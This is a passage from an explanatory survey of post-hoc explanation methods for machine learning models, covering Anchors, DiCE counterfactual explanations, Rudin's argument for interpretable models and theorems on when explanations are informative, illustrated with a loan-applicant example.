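| LendingClub loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Requiring a rule to have no counterexamples is a stricter test than Anchors is meant to pass, since a rule with a precision of 0.95 has exceptions by definition. A counterexample may also be a combination of features that no real person has, but some counterexamples are ordinary. In a small dataset of animals, the anchor for a pit viper was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins, therefore reptile". The dataset also contains a toad, which meets all four conditions, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. The repaired rule has six conditions, including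 a tail and no legs.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how often anchors fail. They used neural networks simple enough to translate into logical formulas, and software that estimates how many inputs satisfy a formula. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 on three datasets. The precision found by counting was lower by an average of 0.34 for census income, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.13 for loans. When they counted only inputs that shared at least half of the features outside the anchor with the original input, the gaps were 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

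The count weights every combination of features equally, while Anchors samples from real data, so these gaps don't prove that its estimates were wrong for its own sampling distribution. They do show that a reported precision of 0.99 can be far off for a different mix of inputs, which a deployed model may well receive. A precision of exactly 1 doesn't depend on the mix. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that such perfect anchors can be informative about complex models where imperfect ones are not.

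### The cost of a guarantee

Guaranteed rules can be computed quickly for some models. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, by Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, gives a fast algorithm for simple classifiers that add up separate contributions from each feature. For the boosted trees, repairing an anchor took between 0.12 and 8.26 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. Finding guaranteed rules for neural networks is much harder because, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out, each check is an NP-complete problem, and one explanation can require hundreds of checks.

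*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time by using approximate checks that can release many pixels at once. On small networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs, it took 5 to 9 seconds per image, compared with 14 to 185 seconds for the earlier VeriX+. The approximate checks never release a pixel wrongly, but they may keep some that aren't needed. Its rules still fixed 122 to 333 pixels on average, which is too many to read as a rule.

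In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), an explanation took 14 to 48 seconds per image for networks with up to 100 hidden units, and from 45 minutes to more than seven hours for larger image networks. In the digit experiment with the largest network, which has about 17 million parameters, the rule fixed 452 of the 784 pixels on average, in every case because the solver ran out of time before finding a counterexample. A looser definition of an explanation, which separates pixels known to matter from unresolved ones, cut the time to between ten minutes and just under two hours.

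The guarantees for these image networks are also narrower than the one for boosted trees, because they cover only inputs in which each free pixel changes by no more than a set amount. They therefore don't cover cutting a watermark out of a photograph, which was the decisive test in the horse example. It takes less computation to require that the rule hold without exception in a sample, such as the training data. Létoffé and colleagues describe this as a rigorous alternative to Anchors.

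### Narrow rules and competing rules

Some predictions have no short anchor. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model classified a married blue-collar worker as earning more than $50,000 a year, with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to the record would have reversed the prediction. The anchor needed nine of the twelve features, including country, race, age range and occupation. This anchor correctly shows that the case is close to the decision boundary, but it reveals little else about the model and applies to very few other people.

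Other predictions have several anchors. The lender approves an applicant with high income, low debt and long employment. "High income, low debt" guarantees approval, and so does "high income, long employment". Both rules have a coverage of 1/4, so the choice between them is arbitrary, and a user who sees only one won't learn that the other would also have been enough. Guaranteed rules, or abductive explanations, have the same problem. The applicant with low income, high debt and short employment has two, "low income" and "high debt, short employment". Although one is shorter, removing a condition from either would break the guarantee.

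Two anchors computed for different inputs can also apply to the same new case but predict different classes. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely at high precision and suggest alerting the user if one occurs and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

### The original user study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model's behaviour, using 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the census and reoffending data, participants looked at ten predictions without explanations, then at one explanation, then at a second. Before the explanations and after each one, they predicted the model's output for ten new cases, and could answer "I don't know". Each participant used Anchors for one dataset and LIME for the other. LIME gives each feature a positive or negative weight. A similar test used two images and the system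 that answers questions about photographs.

In this study, precision is the share of participants' predictions that were correct, and coverage is the share of cases for which they made one. After one explanation, the results in percent were:

| Task | Precision: no explanation | Precision: LIME | Precision: Anchors | Coverage: LIME | Coverage: Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
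| Reoffending | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Photograph 1 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Photograph 2 | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

Participants with anchors were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the census data compared with 28.5 with LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors. However, much of the advantage came from participants knowing when not to answer. On the census data, those with LIME predicted roughly 61 percent of all cases correctly and 28 percent wrongly, while those with anchors predicted 43 percent correctly and none wrongly. When participants saw a second explanation, the order reversed on both datasets. LIME moved slightly ahead on the census data, with 89.9 percent precision compared with 87.4 for Anchors. On the reoffending data, where LIME had led by 0.3 points, precision was 72.9 percent with LIME and 95.8 percent with Anchors.

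The study was small, and its participants knew more about machine learning than most loan officers do. It also tested whether people could predict a model's output, which is a different task from finding the model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated fault-finding with examples but did not test it. Hase and Bansal later ran a trial of several explanation methods, including Anchors.

### Using an anchor to find a fault

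When the photograph system answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", the anchor was the word "What". For that photograph, the system would answer "dog" to almost any question beginning with "What", including one about the floor. A developer can see that this rule is absurd without knowing the system's internals, and can confirm that it holds by typing in a few more questions. In the reoffending model, one anchor for the prediction "re-arrested" included being male and black. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions.

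A single anchor usually applies to few cases. For boosted trees on the reoffending data, the average anchor covered 4.8 percent of test cases. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore select a set of anchors that together cover as many cases as possible, and ten well-chosen rules covered about half. A developer can then check this short list for conditions that shouldn't be enough to determine a prediction.

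A sensible anchor doesn't rule out that the model also relies on an irrelevant feature. If either a horse or a watermark is enough for the prediction "horse", a picture containing both has two anchors, and the software may return only the horse. A developer who suspects the watermark has to test its effect directly or run Anchors on pictures that contain the watermark but no horse.

The anchor identifies facts that were enough for an applicant's rejection. Ada can infer that earning more won't help while her debt stays high and her employment short. But changing those facts so that the rule no longer applies doesn't guarantee approval. The applicant with low income, high debt and short employment could receive the same rule, and would still be rejected after paying off the debt.

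## How DiCE finds changes that reverse a decision

Unlike Ada's anchor, a counterfactual explanation shows her a change that would get her approved. It is an altered version of her application that the model approves, such as the same application with low debt. Researchers call the change recourse if the affected person can make it.

### The nearest counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by the closest input that would have received the desired output. Given an input x, a model f and a target output y′, they look for the altered input x′ that minimises

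λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs far from the target, and d measures how far the altered input is from the original. The search repeats with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The result depends heavily on d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. They then asked what would give each student exactly the average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. When d was the sum of squared differences, the counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible, and an exam score of 45.9. A change of one grade point had counted the same as a change of one exam point, although grades vary far less. They then divided each feature's change by its median absolute deviation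 (MAD), which is the median distance of the feature's values from their own median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

With this distance, the counterfactual kept the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the counterfactual easier to read.

### Validity, proximity and diversity

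A single nearest counterfactual may require something the person can't do. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore designed DiCE to find k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together. It minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term measures validity, or whether the model assigns the counterfactual to the desired class. The loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's raw score for that class before conversion to a probability. A counterfactual with a 30 percent probability of approval has a loss of 1.85, one with 60 percent has a loss of 0.59, and one above 73 percent has no loss. Penalizing every shortfall from 100 percent would push the search towards larger changes than the person needs.

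The second term measures proximity. For numerical features, dist is the average change in units of the MAD, and for categorical features it is the share that changed.

The third term rewards diversity through det(K), the determinant of a matrix K whose entries, 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), measure the similarity between each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it falls to 0 when they are identical.

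In Ada's case, distance can simply count changed features. The lender's model approves only three kinds of application, and all of them have a high income, so Ada's possible counterfactuals are low debt, long employment, or both. The default weights are λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. Since all three counterfactuals are valid, the first term can be left out:

| Pair of counterfactuals | Average distance from Ada | Similarity | Diversity | 0.5 × distance − diversity |
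|---|---|---|---|---|
| low debt; long employment | 1 | 1/3 | 8/9 | −7/18 |
| low debt; low debt and long employment | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| low debt; low debt again | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The pair in the first row scores best. Its two counterfactuals differ in both debt and employment, so their distance is 2, their similarity is 1/3 and their diversity is 1 − 1/9. Ada can soon achieve only low debt, but the two changes count as equally easy in the objective.

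The applicant with low income, high debt and short employment has two nearest counterfactuals, which combine a high income with either low debt or long employment. They show that income and one other feature both have to change, which neither the SHAP scores nor an anchor showed.

### Search, sparsity and user constraints

The lender's table is small enough to check every application. For larger models, DiCE starts all k counterfactuals at random points and improves them together by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, up to 5,000 times. The original version therefore needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, such as a neural network. Later versions of the software also offer a genetic algorithm, which doesn't have this requirement.

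A categorical feature such as home ownership has no intermediate values, so DiCE gives each option a number between 0 and 1 during the search. A penalty makes these numbers sum to 1, and at the end DiCE picks the option with the largest number.

The search can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, or at one that isn't valid. A valid DiCE counterfactual is what Günther and colleagues call weak, because it has a different label but need not be the closest input that does. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reviews exact solvers, which can guarantee the best solution but are harder to apply to large models.

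Gradient descent tends to shift many numerical features slightly. DiCE then runs a sparsity step, which returns slightly changed features to their original values one by one for as long as the prediction stays reversed.

Users can limit the range of a feature, attach a weight to features that are hard to change, or rule out changes to a feature. If Ada rules out changes to her employment, low debt is the only counterfactual left, and asking for a second one can only produce a duplicate.

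### Performance in the original tests and later benchmarks

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on small neural networks trained on census income, LendingClub loans, German credit and the COMPAS reoffending data. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when the researchers requested ten at once. Searches without the diversity term produced more duplicates as the number requested grew. However, diversity put DiCE's counterfactuals further from the original input than those of the simpler searches.

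The DiCE paper tested the counterfactuals on a simple classifier that stood in for a human user, not on people. The classifier gave each new case the label of the most similar example it had seen, and its only examples were the original input and the counterfactuals. With four counterfactuals on the census data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for identifying nearby cases of the opposite class was 0.44, compared with 0.19 for LIME. This shows that the counterfactuals contain usable information about the model, but not that people would use it in the same way.

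Later studies confirm DiCE's high validity on most datasets. In *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on two datasets and nearly all were valid on a third. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found a validity of 96 to 100 percent on three datasets, but as low as 68 percent in some settings on hospital triage data.

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets and found none that was best on every measure. Among the methods that explain single predictions, DiCE changed the fewest features, but CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals. DiCE's counterfactuals were only moderately plausible, meaning that they lay in regions where real data are fairly sparse. DiCE's average run time fell between those of the fastest method, CCHVAE (11.7 seconds), and the slowest (474.4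 seconds).

Counterfactuals look less plausible when researchers check them against explicit rules. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) collected rules that hold throughout a dataset, such as "nobody under 17 has a doctorate". They wrote some by hand and extracted most automatically. On four datasets, between 55.9 and 100 percent of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule. On the census income data, every counterfactual from CCHVAE, which Furman and colleagues rated as highly plausible, broke at least one rule.

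However, a case can break such a rule and still be realistic. One rule for New York homes states that if a home has more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type, it must be at least as large. A condo of 1,750 square feet with one bedroom and one bathroom breaks this rule, because the data include a condo of 1,400 square feet with two of each. Yet the larger condo could easily exist. Asael and colleagues give alternatives that follow the rules, but one has one bedroom and three bathrooms, which hardly seems more realistic.

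Their remedy alternates DiCE with a solver that moves each counterfactual to a nearby point that breaks no rules. Compared with DiCE alone, distance increased by less than 10 percent on two datasets and by up to 31 percent on a third, but fell on the housing data. Diversity fell by at most 7 percent. The procedure took 1.1 to 10.5 times as long.

A simpler remedy is to return only real cases from the dataset. On three of the datasets, the nearest suitable case was 63 to 197 percent further away than the solver's result, and sometimes no suitable case existed. Returning real cases can also reveal one person's data to another.

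### Changing an input and acting in the world

DiCE changes the model's input, but when a person makes one of those changes in real life, other features often change too. In the lender's table, the applicant with low income, high debt and long employment could reverse the rejection by raising income alone. But if this applicant earns more by moving to a new employer, their employment becomes short. The new application is then identical to Ada's, which the model rejects.

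One change can also help bring about another. The applicant with low income, high debt and short employment needs two changes, but could use a higher income to pay off the debt, so one action might be enough.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) summarises a 2021 proposal by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera to deal with this. Their method, causal recourse, searches for the set of actions that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each feature depends on the others. The search changes a feature, uses the equations to work out what else would change, and runs the classifier on the result.

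Someone has to supply the equations, which Asael and colleagues note are rarely available. Wachter and colleagues did without them because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also had a different use in mind, helping people find errors in their records, where an error in one entry need not affect the others. Their reasoning is sound for checking records, but it doesn't help someone who has to plan an action.

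Mothilal and colleagues suggest an easier remedy that needs only a few known causal facts. After the search, they discard counterfactuals that lower a person's education, or that add a degree without making the person older. In the census data, over a third of the counterfactuals that changed education failed this test. Filtering leaves fewer options, and it detects only the problems that someone thought to list.

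An action that reverses the decision may not improve the outcome the lender cares about. If Ada pays off her recorded debt with money borrowed from a relative, the model will approve her, but she is no more likely to repay the new loan. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines recourse as changing both the decision and the fact it is meant to predict, so borrowing from a relative would not qualify.

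### Recommendations that expire

Recourse takes time, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose Ada spends six months paying off her debt, and the new model approves only applicants with both a high income and long employment. The old counterfactual accurately described the old model, but following it no longer gets her the loan. Mothilal and colleagues state that they assume the model doesn't change, and *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) likewise describes DiCE as a method for fixed, trained models.

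The sparsity step may increase this risk. DiCE's validity loss pushes counterfactuals past the decision boundary until the model gives the desired outcome a probability of 73 percent. Restoring features to their original values afterwards can move a counterfactual back towards the boundary, where a small shift in the model is enough to undo it. Keeping a larger margin would make the advice more durable, but the applicant would have to change more.

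*DiCE-Extended* (2025) adds a fourth term to the objective, for robustness, and reports more valid counterfactuals than standard DiCE. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) searches for changes that work across several models instead of one. On simulated data, its counterfactuals were about 3 percent closer to the original input than DiCE's and improved the true outcome more reliably. Each test averaged only 20 starting cases. Even if today's models agree, a model trained on next year's data may not. A lender could instead promise to honour its recommendations for a fixed period, but would then have to apply an outdated rule to some applicants.

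### Selective and manipulated counterfactuals

A lender can mislead Ada without telling her anything false. If it shows her only the counterfactual with long employment, she may wait for years when she could have paid off her debt in months. Huang and Grote discuss this practice as "explanation hacking", a term from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. Asking for diverse counterfactuals makes the practice harder, but the lender still sets the distances, the weights and the list of features that may change.

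The search is also open to manipulation. Günther and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Slack and co-authors as one demonstration that a dishonest provider can manipulate explanation methods. Gradient descent is vulnerable because a provider that trains the model and runs the search controls both things the result depends on: the starting point and how the model's score varies between the original input and the decision boundary.

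Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their choice on the model. Ada could then ask about low debt herself. However, the answers can expose the lender's proprietary information about the model.

### Contesting a decision

Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision and tries to change the facts behind it, while someone who contests a decision believes it is wrong and wants the lender to revoke it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are weak evidence for contesting a decision. Suppose the model rejects one applicant and would approve another whose debt is slightly smaller. If such similar people should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Sometimes both decisions are right, as when a lender rejects a 17-year-old and approves an 18-year-old who can legally sign the contract.

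They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender's training procedure could have produced any of 100 models with similar accuracy, of which 70 reject Ada and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30 percent chance of using a model that gets her case wrong.

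Ada can also contest the decision if there is an error in her data, such as a debt that she has already repaid. She can overturn the decision by proving the error and showing that the model would approve the corrected application. A counterfactual can help here by showing her which entry to check, because lowering her debt is the change that reverses her rejection. Finally, she can present relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a guarantor for the loan. But there may be no model that includes such evidence, so she would have to persuade the lender's staff.

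All of this requires the lender to train several models, let applicants query the one it uses, and pay people to review new evidence. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that "decision" has a broad meaning in credit scoring. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to these kinds of evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant who learns only that her credit history is "insufficient". She knows the reason but cannot check whether it is accurate or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

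Huang and Grote are more optimistic about one kind of counterfactual. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model rejected but would have accepted if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. The extra year is the smaller change and the more useful advice, but the counterfactual about race gives him grounds to demand a review. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who leave discrimination aside and ask for proof strong enough to reverse a decision, because Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to start a review.

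### What a developer can learn

Anyone with access to the model can easily verify a counterfactual by running the altered input and checking whether the prediction changes. In that limited sense, a counterfactual is always faithful. It shows that the prediction depends on the changed features taken together, but it doesn't fully describe what the model used.

The changes that reverse a decision are often enough to reveal a fault in the model. In one COMPAS example from Mothilal and colleagues, the model predicted that an African-American woman would reoffend, and changing only her race to Caucasian reversed the prediction. In the census data, one counterfactual for a single woman with a low predicted income made her married, gave her a professional degree and increased her working hours. Marriage is unlikely to raise her pay, so a developer can suspect that the model has learned a correlation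 between being married and earning more.

A model may depend on a protected attribute such as race even when a person's counterfactuals leave it unchanged. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white, while those for the white students did not change race. The same model scored all the students, so a developer who looked only at the white students would have missed its dependence on race. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend statistical analysis of many cases to detect systematic bias.

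Changing one attribute at a time can miss discrimination that depends on a combination of attributes. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject a candidate if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. Three yes/no attributes give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023. A model can also discriminate through a substitute for race, such as postcode, and changing only the recorded race will not reveal this.

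For images, the smallest change that reverses a prediction is often spread across pixels and too faint for people to see, so a developer learns little from it about how watermarks or backgrounds affect the prediction. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) explores how more realistic image counterfactuals can help reduce bias.

The settings that make DiCE useful for recourse can hide discrimination. An applicant cannot change race or sex, so sensible recourse software keeps both fixed. No counterfactual can then show that either affects the decision. A developer checking for bias should run the search again with those features free to change.

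## What post-hoc explanations can establish about complex models

SHAP, Anchors and DiCE each describe one aspect of a model that remains too complex to read. Rudin argues for using readable models instead in high-stakes decisions, because post-hoc explanations are bound to be wrong somewhere and the complex model is usually unnecessary.

### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original on every input, people could use it instead of the original, which would then need no explanation. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the original somewhere. If it matches on 90 percent of inputs, someone who receives an explanation can't tell whether their case is among the other 10 percent, so Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

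Even an explanation model that reproduces a classifier's outputs can give the wrong reasons for them. In US data, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a rule based on race could roughly reproduce a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history alone. The explanation would then be "predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may not depend on race, but outsiders cannot check its formula because it is secret.

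### Simple models that match complex ones

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a model with three rules has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. CORELS, the algorithm that found these rules, minimises the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point.

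Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, so this comparison doesn't show that simple models can match complex trained ones. Rudin's other examples are more relevant. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one of them, which Rudin co-developed, won a prize. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger gains.

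These comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, and several come from Rudin's own projects. She claims equal accuracy mainly for data with meaningful features, such as loan records, and accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images.

In a newer comparison, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) added a layer of named concepts between a language model's main network and its output. The layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow over a thousandfold range of training compute. Their largest model scored within about 10 percent of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. However, part of each prediction still bypasses the named concepts, and the result comes from Guide Labs, the company that built the model. Results from language models also can't establish whether the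 same holds for loan records.

### Many equally accurate models

Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to explain why simple models can be about as accurate as complex ones. The Rashomon set contains all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Many models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, so this set may be large. Rudin argues that if the set is also varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. This argument gives a reason to look for such a model but doesn't prove that one exists, and the search can be computationally hard.

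The effect also limits what an explanation of one model can establish about another. The two horse classifiers both did well on the test set, but only one relied on the watermark. Rudin considers this variety an advantage, because an expert can choose the model that uses sensible evidence without losing accuracy. But the expert first has to know what evidence each model uses.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the organisation deploying the black box must prove that no such model exists. That would be very difficult, since a failed search shows only that the developer didn't find one. Her weaker proposal, that organisations report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task, would be easier to enforce.

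In *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025), Swamy, Frej and Käser agree with Rudin about post-hoc methods but not about what should replace them. They expect people to keep using neural networks and call for networks that are interpretable by design. They want explanations to be fast, accurate, actionable, understandable and consistent between similar cases, and argue that current post-hoc methods fall short. Their complaint about speed is too broad, since they put the computing time for SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals at tens of minutes, but TreeSHAP can take less than a tenth of a second.

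One proposed design selects a few features for each input and passes only those to the part of the network that makes the prediction. This is presented as a guarantee that the explanation is accurate. But if the selection depends on the whole input, an unselected feature can still affect the prediction by changing which features are selected.

### In defence of partial explanations

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to those that stand in for the whole model. Ada's anchor, "if debt is high and employment is short, reject", covers only applicants who meet both conditions. The lender's model rejects all of them, so the anchor is correct, and it is simpler than the model only because it leaves out other applicants.

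An interpretable model can provide the same sentence. Rudin describes models that list alternative grounds for rejection, such as "low income, or high debt with short employment". Even if the list is long, the lender needs to show an applicant only one ground that applies. The lender can read it directly from the model, whereas Anchors has to estimate from samples whether its rule holds.

An explanation can also be useful when it is partly wrong. Physicists can ignore air resistance when they describe a pendulum, as long as they know roughly how much it matters. A developer exploring a model doesn't need to know the size of the error, because they can test whatever the explanation suggests. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, used heat maps to find the horse watermark, then edited the pictures and confirmed that it mattered.

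Günther and colleagues accept this defence for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional false lead may do little harm. The defence is weaker when an explanation misses a fault, because nothing prompts the developer to run a test. It also doesn't cover applicants and loan officers who can't test the model and have to rely on the explanation.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues ask what such a person can safely conclude about the model's predictions for other inputs. The answer depends on what the person already knows, which they represent as a class F of possible models. For a model f and an input x₀, they define two smaller sets:

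- F_predict = the models in F that give the same output as f for x₀.
- F_explain = the models in F_predict for which the explanation of x₀ is also correct.

They then draw a random sample of other inputs and consider every pattern of predictions a model could make on it. An explanation is informative if, with probability above zero, F_predict allows a pattern that F_explain rules out. The statement "the model rejected you because its output was 'reject'" is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out none of the patterns that F_predict allows.

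Ada's case shows how much an explanation can rule out. Suppose she knows that the model uses three yes/no features, each equally common and independent of the others. Her rejection settles one row of the lender's table and leaves seven open, so 2^7 = 128 models are possible. Adding her anchor alone settles one more row, the applicant with low income, high debt and short employment, which leaves 64 models. Adding the counterfactual with low debt alone also settles one more row and leaves 64.

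Only one possible model that rejects Ada would give her SHAP scores of +5/24, −7/24 and −7/24. She couldn't tell this from the scores alone, and would have to calculate the scores for the other possible models. An explanation can therefore be informative by this definition without being easy to use.

### Results for SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Ada's SHAP scores are so informative because she knows so much about the model beforehand. Günther and colleagues mostly study numerical features that can take any value, and compare classes of models with and without a limit on their complexity:

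| Explanation | No limit on complexity | Limited complexity |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, interventional | uninformative for decision trees of any depth | informative for trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | uninformative for trees of any depth | informative for trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | informative for trees of any depth | informative for trees up to a fixed depth |
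| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | uninformative for trees of any depth and for continuous functions | informative for trees up to a fixed depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | informative for trees of any depth and for continuous functions | not treated separately |

The proof for SHAP relies on which inputs affect the scores. Interventional SHAP explains Ada's prediction by combining some of her feature values with other people's. Apart from the model's overall average, her scores therefore depend only on the model's predictions for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. If income and debt can take any value, a randomly chosen applicant almost never shares a value with her.

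Ada's SHAP scores don't rule out any pattern of predictions for any sample of other applicants. To produce a given pattern, we can draw a box around each applicant in the sample, small enough to exclude every input that shares a value with Ada, and change the real model's output inside each box to the one the pattern requires. We then adjust the output in some other region, also away from those inputs, to restore the overall average. The new model produces the chosen pattern and leaves Ada's prediction and SHAP scores unchanged.

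The construction needs a tree with enough leaves for all the boxes. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so a large enough sample can use them all. No leaf is then left to restore the average, and the SHAP scores rule out some patterns.

SHAP is also uninformative for additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, if those functions can be trees of any depth. SHAP describes additive models faithfully, since each score is exactly the feature's contribution minus its average contribution. But if a function can jump anywhere, its value at Ada's income gives no information about its value at a slightly higher income.

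### Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals

If an anchor has a precision of 1, the model makes the same prediction throughout the anchor's region. This rules out any pattern of predictions in which a sampled applicant in that region gets a different one. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 allows exceptions, and a sufficiently complex tree can place those exceptions exactly where the sampled applicants are.

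The nearest counterfactual also shows what the model predicts throughout a region around the original input. If it lies at a distance of 2, every input less than 2 away gets the original prediction. Any other counterfactual shows the prediction only at a single point.

DiCE's counterfactuals are of this weaker kind, because its heuristic search can miss the nearest counterfactual and its diversity term can favour more distant ones. An exact search that changes only one feature at a time doesn't help, because it covers only a few lines through the original input, and random inputs almost never lie on those lines.

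Neither exception is easy to obtain for a complex model. Sampling can't prove that an anchor always holds, and exact solvers quickly become slow as networks grow. Giving the recipient more information about the model takes less computation. Suppose the model's score ranges from −1 to 1, its sign determines the class, and it can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. If a counterfactual has a score of 0.4, every input within 0.2 of it must belong to the same class.

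### What the theorems leave open

The definition counts only what a person can rule out with certainty. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 0.95 and ten new applicants from the same population satisfy its rule. The probability that all ten get the opposite prediction is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. A loan officer could reasonably ignore that possibility, but it still counts as possible under the theorem because some tree with the right precision would produce it. Günther and colleagues leave it to future research to study conclusions that are highly probable but not certain.

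The negative results extend to any finite number of explanations, so even a thousand SHAP explanations don't help. The exception is overlapping anchors, which together can imply a region where the prediction always holds. The theorems also allow for every model in a class, including contrived ones that training is unlikely to produce. They cover tabular data, not images or text.

The positive results are modest too. SHAP counts as informative for trees of depth 30, which can have about a billion leaves, but the proof relies on a sample large enough to cover every leaf and doesn't show how to extract the information.

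### Predicting the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) starts from a specific question, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Its main theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and which treat the parts of an additive model separately. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the input being explained.

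A one-feature example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose two models both output 0.5 for an applicant who earns $50,000. Near that income, one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. With one feature, the SHAP score is the output minus the average output. The average depends mostly on incomes far from $50,000, so it can be 0.2 for both models. Income's score is then +0.3 in both, and the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

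Bilodeau and colleagues measure the worst-case chance of a correct answer for each of the two kinds of model. However someone interprets the scores, these two chances add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip. The result requires a class of models that can behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Even in a much simpler class of one-feature curves, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time on average.

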